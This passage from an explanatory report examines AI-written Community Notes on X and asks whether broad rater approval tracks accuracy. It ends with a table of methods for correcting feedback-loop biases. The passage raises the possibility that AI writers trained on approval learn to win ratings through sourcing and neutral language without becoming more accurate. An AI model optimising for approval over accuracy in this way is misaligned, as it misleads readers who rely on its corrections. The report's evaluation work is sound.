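On a random 10% of posts, the system could submit a second note written by a more general version of Grok. This can provide ratings for notes that would otherwise not be submitted because the system usually selects the specialised writer, but only for drafts that have already passed the filters.

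Miller and colleagues judge the writer by its successful notes, views, speed and use of raters' time. They don't separately check whether its notes are accurate, so their results show that it is good at winning broad approval, but not whether its accuracy has improved as much.

### Does broad approval track accuracy?

The best evidence in favour is a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that medical professionals judged 98% of the notes accurate, while Miller and colleagues cite the same study as finding 97% entirely accurate. But the study came before X admitted AI writers, and it covers a subject with plenty of authoritative sources.

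*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that 7% of notes rated helpful cited professional fact-checkers, compared with 1% of those rated unhelpful. This suggests that raters value good evidence, although notes with such links also drew more complaints about missing or unreliable sources.

Accurate notes may fail to win approval. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate that found 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation didn't get enough agreement to appear. If one side rejects a true correction, bridging treats it much like a partisan claim. In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, examined false claims about the US midterm elections and found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US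 election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure doesn't separate posts where raters disagreed from posts where nobody proposed a good note.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested AI notes in more detail. Over three months, their AI writer submitted 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. They built the writer with general-purpose models and didn't train it on community ratings, but it filtered drafts using X's model of what raters like.

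Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found a larger share of the AI notes than of the human notes helpful. Yet only 13% of AI notes qualified to appear, compared with 18% of human notes. AI notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and X's formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Bridging didn't remove the effect of this unequal exposure. When Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher than the human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18.

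In explaining their ratings, raters praised the sources of AI notes more often than those of human notes, and called AI notes biased less often. But among ratings that were less than fully favourable, they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often (24.0%) as human notes (22.6%). Raters' opinions aren't a fact-check, and AI notes received proportionally fewer unfavourable ratings. Still, this suggests that the AI's advantage came more from sourcing and neutral language than from greater accuracy.

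Li and Bakker also used an outside database to rate the cited sources. On a scale from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, sources in AI notes averaged 3.48 and those in human notes 3.21. This measure is useful because it doesn't depend on raters' approval. But the database covered only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes, and a note can misrepresent a reliable source.

Broad approval is therefore a better guide than simple popularity where people divide into camps, but a writer can still learn to win it. Any link between approval and accuracy in human-written notes might weaken once AI writers train on approval. To find out, X could have experts check random samples of successful and unsuccessful notes by humans and AI, and repeat the check as the AI writers change.

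### Which method addresses which fault?

| Method | Fault it addresses | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified evaluation | Selective exposure | It may penalise items that are popular for good reasons |
| Inverse propensity weighting and doubly robust estimates | Selective exposure | They can't recover responses to advice that nobody saw |
| Causal adjustment at each retraining | Selective exposure | It assumes that people's responses stay the same over time |
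| Random exploration | Selective exposure | Some people get worse advice, and ratings may still mislead |
| Separate, clustered or weighted data in A/B tests | Selective exposure, when versions learn from each other's data | The test may have less data or less precise results |
| Adding noise to predictions | Altered ratings or outcomes, but only to detect them | It doesn't show whether the influence is harmful |
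| Hiding predicted ratings, or recording a reading before seeing the AI's | Altered ratings | The system may still choose what people rate |
| Correcting clinical records for treatment | Altered outcomes | It needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect |
| Holdout group | Altered outcomes | Its members lose any benefit from the advice |
| Delayed surveys | A rating that does not measure benefit | Few people may reply, and some harms go unnoticed |
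| Measured results | A rating that does not measure benefit | They can be slow, noisy and expensive |
| Expert review and sycophancy tests before launch | A rating that does not measure benefit | Experts can share mistakes, and tests can miss unexpected problems |
| Bridging-based ranking | A rating that does not measure benefit, where approval depends on people's viewpoints | It keeps any bias that all sides share |
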